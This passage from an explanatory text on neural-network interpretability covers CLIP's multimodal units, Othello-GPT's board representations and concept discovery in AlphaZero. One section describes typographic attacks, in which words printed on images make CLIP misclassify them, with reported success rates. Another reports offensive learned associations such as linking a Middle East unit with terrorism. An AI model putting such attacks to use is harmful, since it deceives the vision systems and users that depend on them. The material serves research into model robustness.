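−log [ e<sup>s·cos(I<sub>i</sub>, T<sub>i</sub>)</sup> / (e<sup>s·cos(I<sub>i</sub>, T<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + e<sup>s·cos(I<sub>i</sub>, T<sub>2</sub>)</sup> + …) ]

where I<sub>i</sub> is the picture's list of numbers, T<sub>i</sub> is its own caption's list, and the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The scale s is a number that training also adjusts, up to a limit of 100. The fraction is the probability that CLIP gives to the right caption. A second term does the same for each caption, with the pictures as the options, and the total loss is the average of the two. Researchers call this a contrastive loss.

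Suppose s is 100 and the right caption's cosine is 0.1 higher than that of every other caption in the batch. CLIP gives the right caption a probability of only 40%, because the small probabilities of the other 32,767 captions add up to 60%. With a lead of 0.2, the right caption's probability is above 99.9%. The loss therefore keeps training CLIP to detect whatever distinguishes a picture's caption from thousands of others.

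This process uses no class labels. Both encoders started from random weights, so no labels from earlier training could have shaped them. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption for each option, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the picture.

### Inside the image encoder

Goh, Olah and colleagues studied four CLIP models in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) and focused on a mid-sized one. They examined the last convolutional layer of its image encoder, which has about 2,560 units. After this layer, the encoder only combines information from across the image and maps the result to the final list of numbers.

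The researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image's pixels step by step to activate a unit as strongly as possible. Because a unit can respond to several kinds of image, they also steered it towards a theme such as faces or text, using a probe that recognises the theme. They collected the real pictures that activated each unit most, and turned English words into pictures to see which words activated it. For a few units, they hand-sorted hundreds of pictures from across the range of activations.

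They judged 76% of 50 sampled units interpretable and grouped many of the layer's units into families. The table gives examples.

| Family | Unit | What activates it |
|---|---|---|
| People | Jesus Christ | Crosses, crowns of thorns, paintings of Jesus, his written name |
| Regions | Northern Hemisphere | Bears, moose, conifer forests, the top third of a world map |
| Emotions | Surprise | Shocked faces, even when mostly hidden; the text "OMG!" |
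| Colours | Yellow | The colour itself; the written words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon" |

Other families include religions, art styles, holidays, brands and periods of time. By a fairly cautious count, about 4% of the units represent a region of the world. The contrastive loss does not seem essential, because Goh and colleagues found similar features in an earlier version that learned to predict caption words instead.

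### The Spider-Man unit

Unit 244 responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, comics and drawings of the character, spider icons, real spiders and a picture of the word "spider". Goh and colleagues compare it with a neuron that neuroscientists found in a human patient in 2005, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, drawings of her and her written name. By contrast, a unit that detects people in an older image classifier responds to photographs of faces but hardly at all to drawings of faces or to text.

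The label "Spider-Man" is a little too narrow for unit 244, which also responds to spiders and to other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. A spider and a man in a red suit look nothing alike, and most people would not put them in one category, but they share a word and a symbol. Goh and colleagues think of such units as the visual version of topics in text, which cover whatever tends to come up together.

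As with the butterfly unit in AlexNet, the pictures that most strongly activate unit 244 can't show how many pictures of Spider-Man fail to activate it. For another unit, Goh and colleagues also chose pictures by what they depict and measured the unit's response to them.

### One unit across its whole range

Goh and colleagues found a unit for Donald Trump in every CLIP model they examined, and he was the only person they found for whom this was true. They sorted about 650 pictures that activated the unit to different degrees into categories. They measured activation from zero, in units of its standard deviation over the whole dataset. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the pictures were related to Trump, including caricatures and political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats.

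This 90% is precision, so it doesn't measure how many members of the category the unit misses. Many members of a rare category can produce activations near zero and still make up a tiny share of the pictures there, because the great majority of all pictures produce activations near zero. Goh and colleagues therefore also searched the internet for photographs of eleven public figures giving a speech at a microphone, kept those with a clear view of the face, and compared the median activation for each person. Trump's photographs activated the unit most, followed by those of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

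Pictures related to black and gay rights were at the other end of the range, with clearly negative values. The original sample had only four such pictures, so Goh and colleagues tested 20 more from an internet search, and most fell three to six standard deviations below zero. These values were measured before the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, so later layers can't distinguish a strongly negative response from a weakly negative one.

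The unit therefore has no natural boundary. It is a good detector of Trump at a high activation cut-off, but also responds to people and symbols associated with him at a lower one. The number of pictures of him that a high cut-off would miss depends on the test set, and clear portraits of him at a microphone are an easy test.

### What the captions supplied

Captions in CLIP's training data often contain the word "Spider-Man", which was very probably one of the search queries used to collect the data. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text included one of 500,000 queries. The queries covered every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, and the titles of Wikipedia articles that people often look up.

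CLIP's training set of 400 million image-caption pairs includes at most 20,000 pairs per query, which averages to at most 1.6 per batch. The correct caption for a picture of Spider-Man therefore competes mainly with captions about other things, and recognising him is often enough to pick it. Training thus strongly favours forming the category, but the caption also works much like a label.

CLIP's loss can bring together a photograph, a drawing and an image of a written word when their captions share words, even though no caption states that the three belong together. If a photograph and a drawing both have captions about Spider-Man, training moves their embeddings towards similar points in the text encoder's output, and so towards each other.

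For a neuron to learn to respond to a written word, some captions must repeat the text in their pictures. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) counted such captions in LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-caption pairs. They found text in 54.6% of the pictures, and in 61% of those the caption repeated at least one of the words exactly. CLIP was not trained on LAION-2B, and the collection's makers used CLIP to select the pairs, which favours captions of this kind. In another collection, assembled without CLIP, 37% of the pictures contained text, and about 6% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, compared with 15% in LAION-2B.

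Lin and colleagues also trained small CLIP models from scratch on different selections of three million pairs. The table shows how well one design recognised ImageNet's classes without further training.

| Training pairs | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% |
| Pictures without text | 22.8% |
| Pictures with text, none of it in the caption | 19.3% |
| Pictures with text that includes every word of the caption | 1.2% |

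Text in the pictures did little harm as long as the captions did not repeat it. When the captions only repeated the text, the model could solve its training task by reading and learned almost nothing about objects. In a larger experiment, Lin and colleagues trained a model on 100 million pairs after removing every picture in which they detected text. The average cosine similarity between a picture of a word and the word itself was 0.163 in this model and 0.317 in OpenAI's CLIP. They conclude that CLIP learned to read from captions that repeat text, and that the ability did not simply emerge.

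The limits of CLIP's reading fit this explanation, since its training captions were mostly in English. Goh and colleagues found a unit for positive feelings that responds to "Thank You", "Merci" and "Danke", but they found no case in which CLIP connected a word in a non-Latin script with its meaning. It could still recognise the script and activate the unit for the matching region.

However, copying does not explain everything, because a caption that repeats the word "lemon" teaches CLIP to recognise that word but not to activate a unit for yellow. When Goh and colleagues compared the activations for pictures of different words, the words closest to "xbox" included "Gaming", "Nintendo" and "Playstation". This suggests that the image encoder represents written words by meaning as well as by spelling. One reason could be that the text encoder already represents topics, as language models generally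 do, and the image encoder has to develop matching features to align with it.

Spider-Man is among the weakest examples of an unnamed category, because the captions supplied the name and, indirectly, most of the grouping. However, they did not require CLIP to represent the grouping in a single unit, since it could have spread the information over many units.

OpenAI reports that CLIP often recognised its researchers' own photographs of San Francisco, and sometimes even identified the neighbourhood. The researchers could not find a San Francisco unit or explain the recognition as a combination of units for ideas like "California" and "city".

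### Categories that no caption states

The Northern Hemisphere unit is a better example of an unnamed category. A caption for a photograph of a moose might include "moose" or "Canada" but is unlikely to include "Northern Hemisphere". Moose, conifers and Canadian place names plausibly occur with many of the same words, which, under the theory of Saxe and colleagues, would explain why they are grouped together. Many region units also respond to the corresponding part of an unlabeled world map.

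Another unit responds to written words such as "depression", "therapy" and "psycho", and more weakly to pictures of drugs and to sad or stressed faces. Goh and colleagues, who call it the mental illness unit, labelled pictures without seeing how much each one activated it. The strongest responses were to pictures connected with mental illness, and the most negative were to pictures of activities such as sports, exercise and concerts. A caption may contain any one of the words, but few captions would mention a clinical term, an insult and a sad face together.

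Some units combine things that do not form a sensible category. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The words in the first group are spelled alike, and the unit appears to have learned what each one stands for. Goh and colleagues suggest that such units might be left over from early training, when CLIP could not yet distinguish the words, though they have not ruled out coincidence.

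CLIP also represents many emotions without giving each its own unit. Goh and colleagues worked out which image units contribute most to the match with sentences such as "I am feeling jealous". Jealousy combined a unit for success with one for grumpiness, and boredom combined relaxation with grumpiness. In a small steering experiment, they gave CLIP a blank picture and raised the activation of the most important unit for each emotion they illustrated. The match with the emotion's name increased each time, which shows that these units can affect CLIP's output.

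### Written words that override the picture

If a written word activates the same units as the object it refers to, writing on a picture should make CLIP misclassify the picture. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. They trained a linear classifier on CLIP's activations to predict ImageNet classes, and it was correct for 74.2% of the pictures. Then they printed a short text eight times on each of 1,000 pictures and counted how often the classifier's answer changed to the class they were targeting.

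| Text added | Class aimed for | Pixels changed | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | Great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

The attack with "shark" might work because CLIP reads the name of the class. The attack with "$$$" worked least often, but it is better evidence for a shared category because the text is not the object's name. Goh and colleagues found this attack by looking at a finance unit that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs.

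The classifier learned to recognise piggy banks from photographs, so unless many of those photographs contained dollar signs, "$$$" must produce activations similar to those for a real piggy bank. The connection could run through several units rather than the finance unit alone. To find out, a researcher would have to hold the finance unit at its normal value while adding the text, and see whether the attack still worked.

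CLIP also relies on written words when used without an added classifier. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) gave it a version of the Stroop test, in which the name of one colour appears in another, such as "red" in blue letters. CLIP had to identify the colour of the letters by matching each picture to a caption such as "The word is written in blue font". On a white background, it chose the colour named by the word in 81.1% of cases and the colour of the letters in 16.7%. On a coloured background, it chose the colour of the letters in 2.4% of cases and the colour of the background in 38%, so not all of its errors came from reading.

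Arias and colleagues found a few units that respond both to a colour and to its written name. These units were in earlier layers than the multimodal units others had reported. They suggest that CLIP lost some of its colour units as it learned to read after initial training on ImageNet, but Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on captioned pictures from the start.

CLIP also uses text in ordinary web pictures. Lin and colleagues erased the text from such pictures by filling in the area from its surroundings. The average cosine similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.336 to 0.297, whereas erasing similarly shaped areas elsewhere in the pictures lowered it only to 0.326. Typographic attacks exploit this use of text, which helps CLIP match pictures to captions, the task it was trained on.

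### Harmful associations

The same process that links moose with conifers can link groups of people with unrelated things. OpenAI reports a Middle East unit associated with terrorism, an immigration unit that responds to Latin America, and a unit that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Such associations also extend beyond single units. When Goh and colleagues compared the activations for pictures of words, "Muslims" was the closest word to "Terrorist" that did not contain "terror", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

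Researchers can miss an association of this kind if they look only at a unit's strongest responses. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 pictures for a unit that responds to East Africa. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other clear national symbols, so anyone who looked only at those pictures would have called it a unit for countries. Medium activations, which are far more common, mostly depended on the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Flags are strong evidence about a place but rarely appear, while every picture of people gives some weak evidence through their appearance.

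A unit for a sensitive subject does not in itself make a model biased. Goh and colleagues found a unit in CLIP that responds to hate speech, which they say could help the model match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. But they also found that CLIP used a unit for Asian culture to match the word "pressured" and a unit that detects overweight people to match "confident". OpenAI expects such associations to persist when people adapt CLIP for other purposes.

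### Pictures in a model trained only on text

CLIP's two encoders were trained together, so its multimodal units might require joint training. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a system built without joint training. It combines GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, with an image encoder trained only on pictures. A single linear layer connects them by converting each of a picture's 196 patches into an input for GPT-J. Only this layer was trained on captions, while GPT-J's weights stayed fixed, and the combined system could then describe pictures.

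The translation from a picture of a horse to something close to the word "horse" seems to happen inside GPT-J rather than in the linear layer. Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the words closest to the layer's output and found that they matched the pictures no better than the words closest to random inputs did.

They then looked for the units responsible. For each picture, they took the first noun in the caption and estimated each unit's contribution to that noun's score by multiplying the unit's activation by how strongly the score responds to small changes in it. They also worked out which words each unit makes more likely. One unit in the middle of GPT-J, for example, is active on patches showing horses and promotes words such as "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

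Removing the 6,400 units with the highest estimated contributions lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while removing the same number of random units from the same layers had little effect. Each set was 1.4% of the roughly 459,000 units of this kind in GPT-J. Some of the difference between the two removals is to be expected, because Schwettmann and colleagues had chosen the first set for its effect on that noun.

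For 12 kinds of object, the areas where these units were active overlapped better with the object's outline than the active areas of random units in the same layers. This is more independent evidence, because the selection method favoured units that contributed to the caption but did not use the outlines.

The experiment suggests that GPT-J had formed categories such as "horse" from text alone, and that pictures could activate them through a simple connection. The word "horse" is a common target for a model that predicts text, so the training signal did name the category, but no target in GPT-J's training called for a response to pictures of horses. Schwettmann and colleagues studied only this system. However, *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) also describes units in models that take both pictures and text. Some of these units respond to the same concept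 in either form, while others respond only to pictures or only to text.

### What sparse autoencoders add

Researchers have since looked for shared categories in CLIP's final output, which represents pictures and captions in the same space. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the outputs of CLIP and three similar models. Almost all of the activity was in SAE features that responded only to pictures or only to captions.

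This is consistent with the earlier findings, because the units Goh and colleagues studied are all in the image encoder, and "multimodal" there means that a unit responds to writing inside a picture. An SAE entry for Spider-Man that is active on photographs, drawings and pictures of his name would still count as responding only to pictures, because captions enter CLIP through the text encoder.

Although CLIP is trained to match pictures with captions, its outputs for pictures lie in one region and its outputs for captions in another. The contrastive loss does little to prevent this because it depends only on the differences between cosines, so cosines of 0.8 and 0.7 give the same probabilities as cosines of 0.3 and 0.2. Because the regions are separate, a sparse autoencoder that keeps only the strongest few entries for each input may pick different entries for a picture and its caption. Papadimitriou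 and colleagues found many entries that responded to only one kind of input even though their directions barely distinguished pictures from captions. They argue that pairs of such entries, one for pictures and one for captions, connect the two kinds of input.

*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) gives more weight to dictionary entries that respond to both pictures and captions. Removing all entries specific to one or the other closed the gap between the two regions, and CLIP could still find the right picture for a caption. The division that Papadimitriou and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to how they built their dictionary. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) avoids a separate dictionary by making CLIP's own features sparse during training. It reports interpretable features that cover both pictures and text, with little loss of performance.

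An SAE can also miss rare categories. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five SAEs with 4,096 entries each on the same activations from one of the models, changing only the random starting point. After matching the entries of different runs as closely as possible, they found an average similarity of only 0.16, but 0.92 for the 512 most active entries, which accounted for 99% of the activity. Common concepts such as "red" appeared in every run, but rare ones such as yaks often did not. Spider-Man is rare in everyday photographs, so an SAE trained on them could easily lack an entry for him even if CLIP has the category.

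SAE entries also tend to be less clean for pictures than for text. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that accepts pictures, and scored how consistent the inputs that activated each entry were. In one layer, the average score was 0.87 for text and 0.49 for pictures. An entry for a park bench, for example, was also active on the grass around it. When they trained the SAE to treat neighbouring, related patches as a group, the average IoU between an entry's active area and the best-matching region rose from 0.52 to 0.59. Qwen's weights did not change, so at least some of the untidiness must have come from the SAE rather than the model.

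## Board games: positions never shown and concepts players had no word for

CLIP's captions name many of the things its units respond to, so it is hard to tell how much the network learned without the captions' help. Board games allow a stricter test, because researchers know the true position and can check a probe's output for every square. The network never receives the position in the Othello studies, but it does in the main chess studies, where researchers look for concepts that help to judge it, including some that players may not have.

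### A network that receives only moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore records where the players placed each disc but not its current colour, which may have changed several times.

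In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in a game from the moves so far. Each of the 60 playable squares had its own token, and all weights started at random. The network received no rules, and nothing in its input marked B4 as a neighbour of C4. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 games between expert players.

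On new games, the random-game version's top-rated move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the expert-game version and 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a network on random games, leaving out every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising games cannot explain the result.

### Reading the board

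Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, to find out whether the network represents the position. The table gives the lowest error rate that each kind of probe reached in any layer. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
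| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes did only slightly better on trained networks than on an untrained one. The nonlinear probes did far better, but they had a hidden layer of their own, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that such a probe might compute the board itself. The same kind of probe got a quarter of the squares wrong on the untrained network, whose weights were random, which largely addresses this concern. The trained network might still do only part of the computation, with the probe doing the rest.

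### Editing the board

Li and colleagues then tested whether the network uses what the probe reads. Suppose the moves so far have left a white disc on E6, and the researchers want the network to continue as if that disc were black. They run the network as far as the fourth layer and stop. From the activations at the latest move, the probe for that layer reads a white disc on E6. They then change these activations in small steps until the probe reads a black one:

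x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

Here x stands for the activations, α for the step size, and L for the probe's loss when the target is the altered board. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed.

The researchers then run the next layer. Its attention still copies information from the unedited activations at earlier moves, so the network may represent the disc on E6 as white again. They therefore repeat the edit after every layer up to the last, then read the network's predictions.

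If the altered board allows ten legal moves, the test takes the ten moves that the network now rates highest and counts one error for each illegal move among them and each legal move missing from them. In 1,000 test cases, the average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game can produce, so the network could not have been recalling which moves usually come next. In those cases, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

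Li and colleagues also used these edits to find which squares each prediction depended on. In the network trained on random games, a predicted move depended almost entirely on the discs that made it legal. In the network trained on expert games, predictions also depended on many other squares, as one would expect given that the experts were playing to win.

### Mine and theirs

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that Othello-GPT represents whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. A linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, while one for "black", "white" and "empty" never got above 75.0% on the same network. The earlier linear probes, whose poor results had suggested that the network stores the board in a complicated form,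 had been trained to classify discs by colour instead of by player.

A linear probe cannot recover the human category, a disc's colour, from whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let a be 1 if the disc on E6 belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when a and b are equal. A linear probe can only add weighted amounts of a and b, and no such sum separates the two black cases (1, 1 and −1, −1) from the two white ones. A nonlinear probe can separate them, which explains why Li and colleagues needed one.

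The 75% is about what a probe would score if it recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc. If 53% of squares are empty, guessing correctly on half of the other 47% gives just over 76%.

"Mine" and "theirs" suit the network's task because a legal move traps the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so one rule covers both players. A network that used black and white would need a separate rule for each. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers risk "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. A low probe score may mean that the network lacks a category, or that the researcher has drawn the boundary in a different place from the network's.

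The new directions made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of a square's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer to turn an opposing disc there into one's own. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as the step-by-step method had done. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) repeated the probes and reported nearly perfect edits. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a linear probe again reached 99.4% accuracy over 58,000 positions.

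Linear directions also help to show where the information comes from. A square never becomes empty again once a disc is placed on it, so the moves played so far are enough to identify the empty squares. A probe for empty squares was 76.8% accurate on the network's input activations and 98.9% after the first attention step. Some attention heads (separate parts of the attention mechanism) take information only from the current player's moves and others only from the opponent's, which fits the division into "mine" and "theirs".

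Nanda and colleagues also found a category they had not expected, the discs that the latest move turned over. A linear probe identified these discs with an F1 score of 97% (F1 combines precision and recall). Subtracting the "turned over" direction for one such disc changed the predicted moves as expected and reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, though it worked less reliably than the other edits.

Separate probes for each square do not show whether the network represents "mine on E6" and "mine on F6" in related ways. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts and looks for a structure that combines them.

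### A board built from local rules

A network can represent a position without replaying the game as a person would. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that Othello-GPT computes the board with many independent rules, each limited to a small area. For example, if the opponent has just played F6 and already had a disc on D6, a rule could mark any disc on E6 as the opponent's. The report does not rule out that the network also has a single general algorithm.

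This network can hardly replay the game move by move, because a game can last 60 moves, each position depends on the one before, and the network has only eight layers to calculate in sequence. In the discussion of *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, one commenter suggests that a collection of local rules may be close to the best solution for a transformer of this kind. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites work that found linear board representations even in transformers with a single layer and a single attention head. Such a network has too few layers to replay a game, so finding a readable board inside a network is not evidence that it replays the moves.

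Local rules could also let the network predict moves without computing the state of the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the probe read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the network's best predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were sometimes all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probe could read the full board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game, few squares are empty and more of those are legal moves, so simpler cues may be enough.

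Yet editing the board still worked in late positions, where it reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The most likely explanation is that the network uses both shortcuts and the board. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the network could use local rules to compute the state of each square. If it does, the 64 squares may not always fit together as one possible position. Even a probe that is 99.6% accurate per square would read all 64 correctly in only 77% of positions if its errors were independent. The errors probably cluster late in the game, when accuracy drops, so the real share may be higher.

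### Testing a model by its continuations

Probes and edits examine a few squares at a time. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues proposed tests that need only a model's predictions. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes two requirements. A model should treat histories that lead to the same state as equivalent and distinguish those that lead to different possible futures.

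In Othello, the sequence black E3, white F3, black F4 leads to the same position as black F4, white F3, black E3. The same continuations are legal after either sequence, so a model that has learned the game should allow the same ones. The openings C5 and F4 lead to different positions. White can reply on C4, C6 or E6 after C5, and on D3, F3 or F5 after F4.

A model can predict legal next moves almost perfectly and still fail these tests, because two positions may allow the same next moves and differ only several moves later. Vafa and colleagues found that transformers trained on New York taxi routes similarly gave good directions without having a coherent map of the streets, and performed badly when detours were needed. Othello-GPT's 0.01% error rate is therefore not enough to show that it has learned the game's structure.

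These tests depend on a cut-off chosen by the researcher. A language model gives every move some probability, and the test counts a move as allowed only if its probability is above the cut-off. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises this reliance on sensitive thresholds, although it agrees that probes can make a model look sounder than it is. The cut-off matters especially for a network trained on expert games, which should give a legal blunder a very low probability. The test could count this as a failure to recognise that the move is legal.

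The tests also set a stricter standard than the Othello experiments were designed to meet. Two histories that reach the same position can fail to match because of one wrong square, even if the network represents the other 63 correctly and uses them. A network that failed the tests would have inconsistent knowledge of the game, but it could still have a category for a disc on E6.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a follow-up to the work on taxi routes, introduces a test of what a trained model learns easily. Researchers repeatedly fit the model to small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the state of the hypothesised world, and study how it extends each pattern to new cases. For example, one could label a few Othello games by whether black has more discs. If the network relies on the board when learning this new task, it should give the same answer for two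 histories that end in the same position. A network could fail this test even if researchers can read a board from it and it uses that board to predict moves.

*Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) cites results similar to Othello-GPT's in language models trained on chess moves. Linear probes recovered the pieces and squares, and editing those features shifted the predicted moves in the expected way.

### Human concepts in AlphaZero

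AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other games, receives the board position as input, so the position is not a category its network has to form on its own. The network estimates how promising each move is and how the game will end, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, without any human games. The network is trained to predict the move probabilities that the search arrives at and the result of the game, and neither target represents king safety.

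In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether AlphaZero forms human chess concepts that its training signal never names. They took formulas for king safety, mobility, threats and other concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program that relies on human knowledge, and added 116 concepts of their own. For each concept, they trained linear probes on every layer at many points in a training run of one million steps, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. As baselines, they trained probes on the raw input and on the untrained network.

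Many concepts were hard to read from any part of the network until about training step 32,000, when the scores for reading them began to rise quickly. In the trained network, these scores typically rose with depth through the first ten of its 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

McGrath and colleagues tested which concepts influence AlphaZero's evaluations by approximating its expected result with a weighted sum of six Stockfish concepts. Material (the value of each side's pieces) and space had measurable weights by training step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility had them only after step 8,000, and their weights grew substantially from step 32,000. When the sum used only the numbers of pieces on each side, the relative values of the pieces settled close to those taught to beginners.

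This order broadly fits the theory of Saxe and colleagues, because a large material advantage goes with winning in all sorts of positions. As a separate check, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he had seen the other results. He judged that AlphaZero valued pieces only crudely at step 16,000 but soundly at step 32,000. Between steps 32,000 and 64,000, it improved mainly in king safety.

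The evidence is only correlational, because McGrath and colleagues did not edit any concepts in the network. A probe may therefore find concepts that the network doesn't use directly. For example, AlphaZero seems to compute something related to imbalance, another Stockfish formula, without using it directly to judge positions. A probe could read imbalance from early layers but not from the last layer before the network's two outputs, and its weight in the expected result stayed close to zero.

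Some human concepts also became harder to read from AlphaZero's activations as it improved. Stockfish's measure of threats became easier to read at first and then harder, and its measure of material became harder to read from the later layers after about 100,000 training steps. When McGrath and colleagues broke the activations into recurring patterns without using labels, they could not explain most of the patterns in the later layers.

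Some of what the later layers compute may concern future moves. The score for whether a player faces checkmate on the next move kept rising throughout the network instead of levelling off. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found stronger evidence in Leela Chess Zero, a similar program (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). Its network represents its best future moves, and in some positions its choice depends on them, which local rules about the current position alone would not explain.

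### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero's choices

A probe for king safety needs positions that someone has already scored for king safety. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that nobody could label in advance, so they used AlphaZero's choices between possible continuations instead of human labels.

Schut and colleagues began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. These positions were more likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late. For each position, the search produced AlphaZero's preferred line of play and others that it rated worse. The researchers assumed that the preferred line has more of some concept than the others at every step, or less of it if the concept is something to avoid.

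They then looked for a direction v along which the network's activations differ in this way. If z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> stands for the activations after t moves of the preferred line and z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for those after t moves of a worse line, the problem is to

minimise ‖v‖<sub>1</sub> such that v·z<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ v·z<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup> for every t up to the end of the line

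Minimising the L1 norm again tends to give a direction that involves few units. To work, the inequality also needs a minimum gap between its two sides, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. Schut and colleagues narrowed the choice further by adding worse lines that branch off from the preferred line at later points.

In a test on human concepts with labelled examples, the directions satisfied these inequalities in 99% of new cases for the presence of particular pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for Stockfish's concepts. Shifting the activations along the direction for a strategic theme also helped AlphaZero's network solve more puzzles on that theme, so the network can use these directions.

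The search for unlabelled concepts is much less constrained. Schut and colleagues mainly used a layer with 16,384 units, and the lines of play from a single position provide far fewer inequalities than that. So some direction will usually satisfy them all, even if it means nothing in any other position. Most of the work was therefore discarding candidate directions.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

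The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that can be taught to someone else. To test a candidate concept, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the concept was more present in AlphaZero's preferred line than in a worse one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same best move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained this "student" to match the final version's move probabilities in some of the positions and tested it on the rest.

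A student trained on positions for one concept improved much more on new positions for that concept than a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This comparison matters because the final version of AlphaZero is a better player than the student, so any of its moves might teach the student something. The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The novelty filter compared 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with the same number from human games. Schut and colleagues ran both sets through AlphaZero's network and used singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which each set's activations varied. They reconstructed each candidate from the first k directions of each set, and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every k they tried. This removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original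 candidates would survive both filters.

The novelty score compares positions from AlphaZero's games with positions from human games, using activations from AlphaZero's network for both. It doesn't directly measure what people know, because a grandmaster could understand an idea that rarely occurs in human play. The candidate concepts also came from AlphaZero's games, which may make them easier to reconstruct from those games. Whether the concepts were new to people had to be checked with the players themselves.

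### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept, without being told what the concepts were. They first attempted the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for them, and finally attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

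| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but one of them gave 5 of the 11 additional correct answers. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. If improvement and decline were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

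Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Each change is a whole number of puzzles, and eight gains, three ties and two losses that add up to 11 can't have a standard error below about 0.3. Even at 0.3, the average gain would be nearly three standard errors above zero, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

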